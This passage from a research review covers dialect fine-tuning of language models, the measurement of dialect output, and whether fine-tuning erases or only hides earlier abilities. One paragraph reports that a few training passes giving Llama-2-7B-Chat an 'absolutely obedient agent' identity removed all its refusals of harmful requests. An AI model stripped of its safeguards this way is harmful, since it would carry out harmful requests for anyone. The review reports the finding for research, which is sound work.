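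When annotators had to choose among the three methods, DPO received about half the votes for Indian and Northern British English. For Australian English, GSPO led with 36 per cent, barely above the third expected by chance. GRPO came last for all three varieties. This ranking is weak evidence, because the two annotators for Indian English chose the same answer for only three of the 25 prompts. The finding that GRPO adds nothing to fine-tuning is better supported, because the counts of dialect features for Llama and Qwen are consistent with it.

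GRPO also weakened one model's general ability. In the broad route, Llama's score on the hard reasoning tasks fell from 45.6 to 30.7 with GRPO but rose to 48.0 with DPO.

### Saudi Arabic and a dialect tag

Modern Standard Arabic is the language of news and education, but nobody speaks it natively. *Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM* (Barmandah, 2025) used LoRA to train ALLaM-7B, a Saudi model, on 5,466 synthetic pairs of instructions and answers, half in the Hijazi dialect of western Saudi Arabia and half in the Najdi dialect of the centre. In one version of the training data, each instruction began with a tag naming the dialect. A classifier then labelled the models' answers to unseen instructions.

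| Version of ALLaM | Answers labelled as Gulf Arabic | Leakage of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.0% | 32.6% |
| Trained without tags | 80.5% | 9.3% |
| Trained with tags | 84.2% | 6.2% |

Leakage is the average probability that the classifier gives to Modern Standard Arabic. Training a LoRA adapter on a few thousand examples was enough to remove most of it, and what remained appeared mainly in response to formal prompts. Barmandah didn't test whether the trained models could still write standard Arabic on request.

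The tag made much less difference than the training. Native speakers rated the dialect at 68.8 out of 100 with tags and 66.9 without, though each figure comes from a single training run. A tag might be more useful for choosing between Hijazi and Najdi, but the classifier has only one label for the whole Gulf, so it can't show whether the model chose correctly. Training also made the models' answers much more alike. Their overlap with one another, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.02 to 0.66 after training with tags.

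### Five dialects in the AMIYA competition

AMIYA, a research competition held in 2026, covered the dialects of Egypt, Morocco, Palestine, Saudi Arabia and Syria. Its main measure of dialect, ADI2, multiplies a score for how far a text departs from standard Arabic by the probability that the text is in the requested dialect. Text in standard Arabic therefore scores close to zero, and so does fluent Egyptian when the request was for Syrian.

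Gaber, Allam and colleagues (2026), in *MBZUAI at AMIYA Shared Task 2026*, first scored 12 models without further training. Some were base models, which have had only pretraining, and others were instruct models, which have also learned to follow instructions. For prompts in Egyptian, the base version of Fanar, an Arabic model, scored 0.72 and its instruct version 0.16, while Qwen3 scored 0.51 and 0.11. Both families showed the same pattern in the other four dialects. So the tendency to answer in standard Arabic may come partly from instruction tuning, not only from the imbalance in pretraining. Llama was an exception, with 0.27 for the base model and 0.41 for the instruct model.

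A base model continues a text in the variety the text is written in, and it could score well just by repeating parts of the prompt. Continuing a text is different from writing in a dialect on request. When the prompt was in English and asked for the Egyptian dialect, none of these three base models scored above 0.03.

Gaber and colleagues then tried two ways of ordering continued pretraining. The curriculum version trained models on standard Arabic and English first and then on dialect alone, while the mixed version trained them on everything together. If the latest data have the most influence, the curriculum should produce more dialect. In small trial runs with three model families and five dialects, the mixed version was better at answering dialect prompts in eight comparisons and the curriculum in four, with three ties. The largest differences favoured mixing. For example, Gemma scored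 0.22 in Saudi dialect with mixing and 0.06 with the curriculum.

The comparison is hard to interpret because the dialect-only stage used a third of the learning rate and both versions ended with the same instruction tuning. Gaber and colleagues conclude that the better order depends on the model. Fine-tuning an instruct model directly usually worked better than continued pretraining in either order. Llama, for example, scored 0.72 in Moroccan with direct fine-tuning and 0.41 with either order.

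The fine-tuning task also affects how much a model writes in dialect. Mutal, Al Almaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Aladdin-FTI @AMIYA Three Wishes for Arabic NLP*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to translate between dialects, standard Arabic and English. It translated better afterwards, but its dialect score in open-ended writing rose only a little, and not reliably. A model can therefore learn a dialect's words as translations without using them much when it writes freely. Training it to complete dialect sentences from their first three words raised the dialect score much more but left it poor at translation. Training on both tasks improved both abilities. For Llama-3.1-8B, training on both raised the dialect score from 0.065 to 0.233, about the same as a model with 120 billion parameters without this training.

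Alali and Issam (2026), in *Maastricht University at AMIYA*, found a similar difference with Jais-2, an Arabic instruct model. Training on raw Moroccan sentences raised its Moroccan score from 0.18 to 0.44, while training on translations raised it only to 0.26. So raw text changed what this model wrote, unlike the English corpus that Painter and colleagues used. The results may differ because the Moroccan experiment used 10,000 sentences in one dialect, while the English corpus contained formal text in 18 varieties, although the two studies also measured dialect differently.

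### Choosing among 13 Arabic dialects

Training on many dialects at once seems to be harder. For *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*, Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) collected 3,471 short conversations from 13 countries, each in both standard Arabic and the local dialect. They asked models to write the next line in one of the two varieties, before and after supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the share of lines that an automatic language identifier assigned to exactly the requested variety.

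| Model | Standard requested, before and after | Dialect requested, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5% and 70.0% | 6.4% and 12.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.7% and 74.4% | 4.1% and 7.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.0% and 76.9% | 16.4% and 17.0% |

Fine-tuning roughly doubled how often two of the three models wrote in the requested dialect, but they still failed about nine times in ten. All three also became worse at writing the standard variety when asked. The training weakened their default to the standard without teaching them to write reliably in the dialects. Without any fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the requested dialect 45.4 and 50.5 per cent of the time, respectively.

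Some of these failures are probably errors by the identifier. It classified only 71.8 per cent of GPT-5's lines as standard Arabic when the prompt requested standard Arabic, and a short line can be correct in several varieties at once.

### Standard forms inside dialect sentences

Leakage often mixes dialects within a sentence. When told to write European Portuguese, weaker models in Ferreira and colleagues' tests combined some European vocabulary with Brazilian grammar. They also used Brazilian words such as *ônibus* (bus) and *geladeira* (fridge, which is *frigorífico* in Portugal).

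One of Painter and colleagues' models, trained with GRPO for Northern British English, wrote advice about how to "make decisions that align with me core values". It used the Northern "me" for "my", but the rest of the phrase resembles corporate writing.

The fine-tuned Gemma-2 model that Al Kautsar and colleagues tested mixed Moroccan and non-Moroccan forms in a line about preparing for Ramadan. It used *bāsh*, the Moroccan word for "so that", and put the Moroccan plural ending *-u* on the verb for "we keep". But it left the ending off the verb for "we make", as standard Arabic and the eastern dialects do.

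Such mixtures may come from the fine-tuning data rather than from pretraining. Multi-VALUE adds dialect features to standard sentences, so a model that learned perfectly from its output would write standard English with a few Northern pronouns. Al Kautsar and colleagues, whose annotators translated their dialogues from standard Arabic, acknowledge that traces of the original style remain. Other researchers look for the source of leakage in models' hidden states, but in these two cases the fine-tuning data could account for much of it.

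### What classifiers, judges and human panels miss

Different ways of measuring the same output can give very different results.

| Output | One measure | Another measure |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabic from Llama-3.1-8B without dialect training | Classifier: 65.6% Gulf Arabic | Saudi raters: 28 out of 100 for dialect |
| Saudi Arabic from the Jais-2 and Aya systems in AMIYA | ADI2: 0.46 and 0.10 | Human ratings of adequacy: 1.1 and 2.1 |
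| Dialect lines from GPT-5 | GPT-5 as judge: 0.96 out of 1 | Identifier: requested dialect 45% of the time |
| Australian English after targeted and broad GRPO | Phi-4 as judge: targeted more dialectal in 100% of comparisons | Annotators: 34% |

Dialect classifiers have to choose from a fixed set of labels, and they can fail on kinds of text they were not trained on. Painter and colleagues trained a classifier on examples of sentiment and sarcasm, and it labelled over 80 per cent of the Northern British answers as Australian. It also labelled 88 per cent of fine-tuned Llama's Australian answers correctly, but that is weak evidence of dialect if it labels nearly everything Australian. In Barmandah's study, the classifier gave Llama a high score, which suggests that the classifier also overestimated how much Saudi dialect ALLaM wrote before training. The human raters never scored that version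 of ALLaM, so their ratings can't show whether it did.

A classifier's score becomes less informative once a system optimises for it. For AMIYA, Alali and Issam's system generated 20 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest ADI2. It achieved the best ADI2 of any team for Saudi, but human raters gave its answers much lower marks than those from the Aya model that Gaber and colleagues submitted. A high dialect score can therefore accompany poor answers, though the text may still have been dialect, because the raters were scoring adequacy and fluency.

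Model judges can take instructions into account, but their verdicts depend heavily on how researchers prompt them. In the comparison between dialect fine-tuning and ordinary instruction tuning, Microsoft's Phi-4 favoured the Northern British model 32 per cent of the time. When the prompt included a list of Northern features, that rose to 60 per cent. For Australian English, the list raised the figure from 43 to 81 per cent, although human annotators were evenly divided. A judge that looks for listed features will tend to reward the same things as a feature-based reward. (Reward models are judges too, and some of them disfavour African American English.)

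The Portuguese judge, Gemini, was more reliable. Its agreement with two experts was 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.69 between the experts and 0.42 and 0.57 for two classifiers. Gemini judged its own answers as well as those of other models, but a second judge, Gemma-4-31B, gave it similar scores. But European and Brazilian Portuguese are both well-documented written standards, and a judge is likely to do worse with a variety that has little written text.

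Li and de Wynter (2026), in *The Hrunting of AI*, examined this problem in African American English, three regional dialects of England and West Frisian, a minority language of the Netherlands closely related to English. They had models answer 1,000 prompts in each variety, and three native speakers rated the answers. The speakers approved 97.6 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's answers in Yorkshire English, 58.3 per cent in Cornish English and 39.0 per cent in West Frisian. The prompts named the variety, but some answers for Cornish English were in Cornish, a Celtic language, and some for West Frisian were in Dutch.

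Agreement between raters was nearly perfect for Yorkshire and African American English (0.96 and 0.98) but only 0.51 for Cornish English. Model judges agreed with people most where people agreed with each other. When Li and de Wynter fine-tuned Qwen3-8B as a judge on the human ratings, its agreement with people rose from 0.15 to 0.40 for Cornish English but hardly changed for Geordie, the dialect of Newcastle. They argue that developers will find it hard to improve models in dialects whose speakers disagree about what counts as good.

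The good results for the other two dialects may be less impressive than they look. For African American English, the fine-tuned judge was right 91.6 per cent of the time and had an F1 score of 95.6. (F1 combines the share of its approvals that were correct with the share of good answers it approved.) If a judge approved everything and was right 91.6 per cent of the time, its F1 would be

2 × 0.916 / (1 + 0.916) = 0.956,

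which is the same result. The Yorkshire figures, 96.0 and 98.0, also match. When almost every answer is good, neither agreement nor accuracy shows whether a judge can recognise a bad one.

Human panels can notice that a sentence sounds wrong without being able to name the feature, but most panels in these studies were very small. Barmandah used three raters. Painter and colleagues used two people per variety, chosen because they said they knew it well, and for Australian English their agreement was close to chance. The Australian results may be weak because the models wrote too little recognisable dialect, or because the two annotators had different ideas of what written Australian English looks like.

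## Whether lost behaviour is erased or only hidden

When a model fine-tuned on a dialect stops writing the standard language, a recovery test can show whether it still has the ability. Researchers can change the prompt, retrain the model briefly, or undo part of what fine-tuning changed. If the ability returns faster than the model could have learned it from scratch, the model had kept at least some of it. The idea comes from psychology, where Hermann Ebbinghaus reported in 1885 that forgotten material takes less time to relearn than it took to learn. Psychologists call this effect savings.

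A model that once learned a fact could relearn it faster simply because it has met the words before, so comparing it with a model that never learned the fact isn't always enough. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, separated memory of the fact from familiarity with its words by using invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". One version of Qwen2.5-1.5B learned the fact, a second saw the name and the answer in separate sentences, and a third learned a wrong answer to the same question. Training all three on other new facts then removed most of the first version's advantage.

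When Zhou taught all three versions the correct fact, the version that had learned it before needed about 0.7 fewer updates than the second version. A new fact took about four updates, so this was a reduction of roughly 18 per cent. Having learned a wrong answer gave no detectable advantage. The benefit of earlier learning stayed about the same while the model's recall of the facts fell and partly recovered, so its answers were a poor guide to that benefit.

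### Fine-tuning as a thin layer

In an early study, *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to count letters in strings, mostly the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned them to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, *b* always occurred exactly once more than *a*, so a model could succeed by counting *a* and adding one. These models soon failed when asked to count *a*. Yet a probe could still read the number of *a*s from their hidden states, and after fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the old skill. Jain and colleagues call the small added computation a wrapper, because the old computation still runs and the addition only changes its result. Higher learning rates altered more of the original computation.

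They also trained models to write children's stories, fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, and then retrained them to write twists again. The control was a model that had seen no twists in pretraining. With one of the three fine-tuning methods, both models started at the same level:

| Retraining steps | Twists after fine-tuning had removed them | Twists in the control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
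| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from as few as 16 stories. The loss is firmer evidence, because in the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

The broader superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model gains nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly selects how to present it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* makes this measurable by defining the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score using the model's weights. The tasks tested covered mathematics, translation and following instructions, and programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong results on some of them. By comparison, a model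 with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

Critics of the hypothesis, including Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025), point out that scores on many tasks keep rising through a great deal of fine-tuning. The program lengths partly support them, because the programs that got the best scores from a model with only pretraining were typically megabytes or gigabytes long. A short program shows how little information an adaptation can need, but ordinary fine-tuning may change the model much more than necessary and could damage old abilities.

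### Spurious forgetting

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) coined the term "spurious forgetting" in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They looked first at safety training. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every harmful request in a test set, but refused none after ten passes over ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent. Ten passes over ten refusals then restored the refusal rate to about 99 per cent. This result alone is weak evidence that the behaviour was only hidden, since ten refusals might also teach a model to refuse if it had never learned to.

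Their main experiment is much harder to explain away. They wrote biographies of invented people, with details such as a birthday, home city and university, and pretrained a model on 100,000 of them. They then trained it to answer questions about these people, and after that about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent.

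For the recovery test, Zheng and colleagues retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, so the retraining could not have supplied the answers. Accuracy was close to 100 per cent when they ran the test after the first 150 steps on new people, and 96 per cent when they ran it at the end of that stage. The model had kept the facts and lost what Zheng and colleagues call task alignment, the ability to apply its knowledge to a particular kind of question.

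They traced most of the early damage to the lower layers, which process the input first, and proposed freezing them:

| Method | Accuracy on old questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| Freezing the lowest seven layers and stopping early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replaying 20% of the old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |

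Freezing layers needs no old data, but it recovers much less than replay. It can also hinder learning when the new material is unfamiliar. In a test that repeatedly edited a model's facts, freezing one layer after the first round raised the success rate from 62.5 to 70.9 per cent, but freezing six layers from the start lowered it to 51.5 per cent. A dialect with its own spelling might need changes in the frozen layers.

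### Collapse, recovery and erosion

In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, most of the lost accuracy came back only after old questions were added back to the training data. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found that, in one case, training on new facts alone first hid the old ones and then partly restored them.

They also used invented biographies. They split the possible answers to each question, such as home cities, into two halves. People in group A had answers from the first half, and people in group B had answers from the second. A small transformer learned both groups together, then trained on 500 new people without seeing the original groups again. When the new people's answers came from both halves, the model forgot A and B slowly and steadily. When they came only from B's half, recall of B held up at first, but recall of A collapsed to 12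 per cent, recovered partly as the model learned the new people, and then declined slowly.

At the lowest point of the collapse, the model still ranked the correct answer first among the answers in A's half for 86 per cent of the old facts. It could still tell those answers apart, but it now ranked answers from the other half higher.

### Why the old facts move together

To explain this, Palit and colleagues built a minimal memory that links keys (the questions) to values (the answers). The key for fact i is

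k_i = √α·μ + √(1−α)·e_i.

The vector μ is the same for every fact, e_i is a random vector specific to fact i, and both have length 1. Random vectors in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the number α approximately sets the overlap between any two keys.

A weight matrix W₁ turns each key into a hidden state, h_i = W₁k_i. A normalisation step rescales the state to a fixed length, and a second matrix converts it into a score, or logit, for each possible answer. When the memory trains on a new fact, the update to W₁ moves every other hidden state in proportion to the overlap between the keys. Averaged over the new facts, the rate of change of an old state is

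dh_a/dt ≈ −α·δ̄,

where δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact it is, so all the old states move in the same direction at the same speed.

The average error is large at first because the memory's predictions are spread over both halves of the possible answers, while all the correct new answers lie in one half. Every new fact therefore pushes the memory towards that half. If the new answers come from both halves, these pushes largely cancel. The shared push also takes effect much faster than the memory learns individual facts. With 128 new facts and α = 0.5, a fact's own error enters its hidden state with a weight of 1/128, while the shared part has a weight of 1/2, which is 64 times as large.

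### Why normalisation reverses the shift

Normalisation fixes the length of the hidden state, so a larger shared shift leaves less room for the part that identifies each fact. If the shift is perpendicular to that part and equally long, normalisation shrinks the part to 1/√2 (about 71 per cent) of its former size. This shrinkage helps while the memory is giving confident wrong answers about the new facts, because it weakens those answers. Once the memory has learned the right answers, the shrinkage weakens them too, and training starts to undo the shift.

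In Palit and colleagues' simplified equation, the shift grows when

σ·γ_shared − s·γ_own

is positive and shrinks when it is negative. Here s is the size of the shift and σ the size of the fact-specific part. The two γ terms measure how strongly each part favours the correct new answer over the current prediction. Early on, γ_shared is positive, but it drops towards zero once the predictions have moved to the right half. Suppose that σ is 1, s is 2 and γ_shared is 0.1. While the specific part still points to a wrong answer, with γ_own at −0.5, the expression is 1.1 and the shift grows. When γ_own rises to 0.5, the expression is −0.9 and the shift shrinks. Without normalisation the second term disappears, and in the simulations the old facts never came back.

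Recovery is incomplete even with normalisation. The pull that reverses the shift weakens as the errors on the new facts disappear, and the output weights stay biased towards the new answers. Each old fact also undergoes small changes of its own, called erosion, which nothing reverses. When recall of A was at its lowest in the minimal memory, removing the shared part of the update raised it from 17 to 100 per cent. After about 1,000 steps, the same removal raised recall only from 55 to 91 per cent, and the remaining loss was due to erosion.

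### An illustration with two words for a car

These experiments concern facts and not dialects, so the following numbers only illustrate how a shared shift could hide a standard form. Suppose a model chooses between *voiture*, the standard French word for a car, and *char*, an informal Québec word, with probabilities of 98 and 2 per cent. Their logits differ by ln(98/2), or about 3.9. Dialect training then adds a shared shift of 5 logits in favour of dialect forms. The difference becomes −1.1, and the probability of *voiture* is

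1/(1 + e^1.1) ≈ 0.25.

The split between *voiture* and *char* is now about 25 to 75, so the model usually writes *char*. Subtracting the shared shift of 5 logits restores the split to 98 to 2. But if training had also lowered the logit for *voiture* by 2, through changes specific to that word, subtracting the shared shift would bring the split back only to 87 to 13.

### The test in a pretrained model

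Palit and colleagues did a similar subtraction on OLMo 2 1B. Before fine-tuning, the model recalled 87 per cent of the 422 facts they tracked. In separate runs, they taught it either facts about invented people, with randomly assigned employers and cities, or facts about who manufactured real products. No new answer began with the same token as an old one. They then took the update to each weight matrix and removed the single direction in which it was largest, which typically held about 15 per cent of the update's squared size.

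| New facts | Steps | Old facts recalled | Old facts after removal | New facts recalled | New facts after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random direction of the same size did not change the model's recall of the old facts. Removing the main direction made the model forget some new facts, but the effect differed from stopping training earlier. When both models recalled 66 per cent of the new facts, the edited model recalled 79 per cent of the old ones, compared with 72 per cent for the model partway through ordinary training on products.

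With invented people, the edit restored 49 of the 59 points lost by step 80, but only 32 of the 49 lost by step 400. Erosion probably explains part of the difference. The edit may also have missed more of the shift by step 400, because in the smaller models the main direction of the update matched the shared shift less closely as training went on.

Without the edit, old facts partly recovered during training on invented people but kept declining during training on products. Palit and colleagues suggest that this is because a product's maker can be partly inferred from its name, as with car models. The shared shift would therefore keep helping the model choose among the new answers, so training would not reverse it. But the two sets of facts also differ in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

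### Which data hide and which erode

By this account, fine-tuning hides old patterns when it shifts them all in the same direction, and erodes them when it shifts each one differently. A corpus entirely in dialect, with many forms that the standard lacks, should mostly hide the standard. Erosion is more likely when the corpus uses the standard's words in new ways, or mixes both varieties so that their effects cancel out. Most real dialect corpora would partly hide the standard and partly erode it.

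Ordinary text resembles the products more than the invented people, since the words before a gap are a strong clue to what fills it. If the mechanism applies to dialects, training longer on the dialect alone may therefore never bring the standard variety back. This would differ from rebound, in which a fine-tuned model moves back towards its pretraining.

In the minimal memory, replay reduced the temporary collapse in recall more than the lasting loss. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts raised the lowest recall of the others from 17 to 50 per cent, but their final recall only from 54 to 62 per cent. Replaying a small sample of standard text might likewise keep the standard accessible without protecting its rarer words. Higher learning rates made the collapse deeper, so some of the extra forgetting that Rofin and colleagues found at higher rates may be recoverable.

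### Hidden facts and a forgotten language

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) tested recovery of unlearned facts across English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B facts about 200 fictitious authors, then trained the models to answer that they did not know the facts about two of those authors. When Qwen learned and unlearned the facts in English, its score on English questions fell from 93 to about 3.

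To reverse the unlearning, Xiang and colleagues made a second model unlearn facts about different authors and measured how its hidden states changed on English questions. Subtracting that change from the first model's hidden states recovered about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90 per cent in Gemma, and it also worked for questions in the other languages. The correction could not have contained the missing facts, because it came from unlearning facts about other people. However, Xiang and colleagues tuned its strength on the facts they were testing, so these figures are upper estimates. Training a model to say "I don't know" is meant to change its answers more than the knowledge behind them, so hidden knowledge is less surprising here than it would be after dialect training.

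Changing the prompt can also reveal stored knowledge. Before any unlearning, Qwen models that had learned the facts in English scored 11 on German questions, but gained 61 points when told to answer in English.

The experiment closest to a change of language gives a less hopeful result. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, to imitate children adopted by families abroad. After a switch from German to French, accuracy in German fell within 4,000 updates to 25.9 per cent, about what the model scored when given the wrong audio. They measured this by attaching the old German output module to the changing model, so part of the drop may be a mismatch between the two. When the fully trained model went back to German, it reached 70 per cent accuracy in 14.3 per cent fewer steps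 than a model that had heard only French. It also needed 12.8 per cent fewer steps than a model that had switched from English to French, so having learned some other language first does not explain the faster relearning.

The advantage depended mainly on the lowest layers, which represent sounds before the model groups them into phonemes. When Plantinga and colleagues swapped those layers with a French-only model's, the gap between the two models shrank more than when they swapped other layers. They interpret this as entrenchment of the foundations that later learning builds on. This effect is much narrower than the entrenchment of a whole language, which Constantinescu and colleagues looked for and did not find.

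A model that saves 14 per cent of the work must still repeat the other 86 per cent. Zheng and colleagues' model kept nearly everything, probably partly because its new task was so similar to the old one. A dialect and its standard share far more than German and French do, so a dialect model may keep more of the standard than these speech models kept of German, but neither experiment shows how much more.

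### What a failed recovery test leaves open

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) compared several ways of restoring knowledge that models had unlearned and found that only retraining worked reliably. Removing part of the update, for example, can fail even when the model still stores the knowledge. Zheng and colleagues subtracted the early weight changes that had caused the damage, but accuracy on the old questions rose no higher than 23 per cent while accuracy on the new ones stayed above 99 per cent. Retraining the same kind of model showed that it still stored 96 per cent of the old answers.

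If retraining restores an ability no faster than it teaches that ability to a control model, this is better evidence of erasure, but it cannot rule out a small remnant. Zhou measured a saving of less than one update, which a noisier experiment would have missed. For a dialect model, the right control would be a similar model that had never learned the standard variety, but most large pretrained models probably have no such counterpart.

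## How dialect and standard are represented inside the model

Researchers can examine a model's hidden states as well as its output. Hidden states are the vectors, often of several thousand numbers, that each layer produces for every token. The last layer's vector determines the probabilities for the next token. If a model responds to a dialect prompt in the standard variety, this may be because its earlier layers convert the dialect into something close to the standard.

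Most of the evidence comes from Arabic, because the MADAR corpus contains the same short travel sentences in Modern Standard Arabic and the dialects of 25 cities. The versions of each sentence mean the same thing, so differences between their hidden states should mostly reflect the variety of Arabic.

### Methods for reading hidden states

For a hidden state z, a **linear probe** calculates

y = softmax(Wz + b),

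which gives a probability for each variety. Training adjusts only W and b, and the model stays frozen. Khalak, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *From FusHa to Folk*, explain that researchers keep probes simple so that a good score reflects information in the hidden states, and not something the probe worked out for itself. With 26 equally common varieties, guessing would score 3.8 per cent.

Clustering uses no labels. An algorithm groups hidden states that lie close together, and researchers then check how well the groups match the varieties. Their usual score is **normalised mutual information** (NMI), often defined as

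NMI = 2·I(V; C) / (H(V) + H(C)),

where I(V; C) is the information that a state's cluster gives about its variety, and H(V) and H(C) are the entropies of the varieties and the clusters. It runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). With two equally common varieties and two clusters, NMI is 0.53 if each cluster is 90 per cent one variety, and only 0.1 if each is 68 per cent one variety.

Within one model, cosine similarity compares the hidden states of two versions of a sentence. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. This doesn't work between models, because the hundredth number in one model's vectors has no connection with the hundredth in another's. **Centred kernel alignment** (CKA) gets round the problem:

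CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

X and Y hold two models' hidden states for the same sentences, with one row per sentence and the average of each column subtracted. The bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 if one set of states is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

The **logit lens** takes the matrix that turns the last layer's hidden state into scores for the next token and applies it to earlier layers. Studies that used it on multilingual models suggested that the middle layers work largely in English. But the matrix was trained only on the last layer's hidden states, and earlier layers may store the same information in another form. Sallouh, Popovič and Färber (2026) avoided the lens in *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* because Belrose and colleagues had shown that it can give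 misleading results on modern models.

All of these methods only observe. When researchers intervene, they usually remove a direction from the hidden states or add one.

### What a probe leaves out

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) trained probes on nine models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, using reasoning problems written in both Standard American English and African American English. The probes identified the variety at least 99 per cent of the time. Yet in the last layer, the African American English version of a problem was closer to the standard version than other rewritings that kept the meaning were. The models also did worst on the African American English version, with accuracy falling by 3.1 points, compared with at most 1.2 for translations or text with random typing errors.

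A probe can separate dialect from standard almost perfectly even when their hidden states are very similar, because one small, consistent difference is enough. If two vectors of length 10 differ by 1 in a perpendicular direction, their cosine similarity is 0.995, but a classifier that uses that direction can separate them easily. Neither measurement explains the lost accuracy. A probe can show that a model's hidden states encode which variety the user wrote in, but the model may not use that information to select the variety of its reply.

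CKA is also hard to interpret. Khalak and colleagues compared a model pretrained on 12.6 billion tokens of standard Arabic with models pretrained on single dialects. Even when both models processed the same sentences, their average CKA was always below 0.8. They infer that models trained on standard Arabic miss features of the dialects, and vice versa. But two models trained separately on standard Arabic would also score below 1, and without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to dialect. The models also differed in vocabulary and in the amount of training data, which for some dialects was only a few million tokens.

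Models with a high CKA don't necessarily have similar abilities either. The Algerian model DziriBERT was among the closest to the standard model, but probes trained on its hidden states did poorly on standard text. On dialect text, the standard model was generally better at labelling parts of speech and names, while dialect models tended to be better at judging sentiment. A model that has learned only the standard therefore seems to have access to much of a dialect's grammar.

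### Pushing dialects away from the standard

In *When Alignment Hurts*, Elshabrawy, Kaing and colleagues (2025) argue that the standard takes up too much of a model's internal space, which makes the model worse at writing dialect. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on MADAR to translate in both directions between the standard and each dialect.

During ordinary fine-tuning, the standard became harder for a probe to identify, and the directions that identify the dialects turned away from those that identify the standard. The model's dialect writing improved over the same period, but this is weak evidence for the argument because any two things that rise during training will correlate. The turn was also small, since the angles were already above 80 degrees at the start and 90 degrees is perpendicular.

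To test the idea directly, Elshabrawy and colleagues trained the model again and forced the separation:

1. They trained a probe to tell the standard from the dialects, using a weighted average of all the layers.
2. They applied singular value decomposition, a way of finding a matrix's main directions, to the probe's weights. This gave a set of perpendicular directions U that identify the standard. The probe had two classes, so there can have been at most two such directions.
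3. They added a penalty for the part of the hidden states H that lies in those directions. With P = UUᵀ, the total loss was L = L_LM + 0.01·E[‖HP‖], where L_LM is the ordinary next-token loss and E is the average.
4. They retrained the probe every 500 steps, because the directions move as the model changes.

They scored the results from 0 to 100 with chrF++, which measures the overlap in characters and words with a reference translation.

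| Writing in | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 25 dialects, average | 20.6 | 22.6 |
| Cairo | 16.9 | 21.8 |
| Alexandria | 21.9 | 21.3 |
| Riyadh | 23.0 | 27.0 |
| Algiers | 23.6 | 21.7 |
| Standard Arabic, from English | 18.4 | 15.8 |

The penalty raised scores for 21 of the 25 dialects but lowered the standard Arabic score by 2.7 points, more than the average dialect gain. The original Gemma averaged 11.4 on the dialects, so the gain from the penalty is also modest compared with the gain from ordinary fine-tuning.

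The largest gain, 4.9 points for Cairo, may be due in large part to its low starting score. After ordinary fine-tuning, Cairo had the lowest score of all 25 dialects, five points below Alexandria, also in Egypt. With the penalty, the two cities scored about the same. The dialects of Algiers, Fes, Rabat, Sfax and Tunis gained almost nothing or lost points. Elshabrawy and colleagues suggest that the dialects that benefited least were already well separated from the standard, but they have no explanation for the loss in Algiers.

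Elshabrawy and colleagues call their evidence causal, and the penalty does seem to have improved the model's output in the dialects. It is less clear that the penalty worked by freeing space that the standard had occupied. The model was rewriting a standard sentence from its prompt, so the penalty may simply have discouraged copying. Penalising any direction might also have helped a small model trained on short, repetitive data. Palit and colleagues tested a random direction as a control when they removed part of an update from OLMo 2, but Elshabrawy and colleagues report no such test.

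However, Elshabrawy and colleagues also found that four models they had not fine-tuned tended to score better on dialects whose hidden states pointed in nearly the same direction as the standard's, especially in the early and middle layers. They conclude that a model needs enough alignment between the two to transfer what it knows from the standard, and enough separation to keep the dialect distinct.

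### Overlap without dominance

Sallouh and colleagues asked whether models process dialects through the standard. They gave two multilingual models, BLOOM and mGPT, 400 MADAR sentences in each of the 25 dialects and in the standard. They used each token's hidden state to estimate the probability that the token belonged to each of the 26 varieties. A variety's **dominance score** is the average probability it receives from the tokens of all the other varieties.

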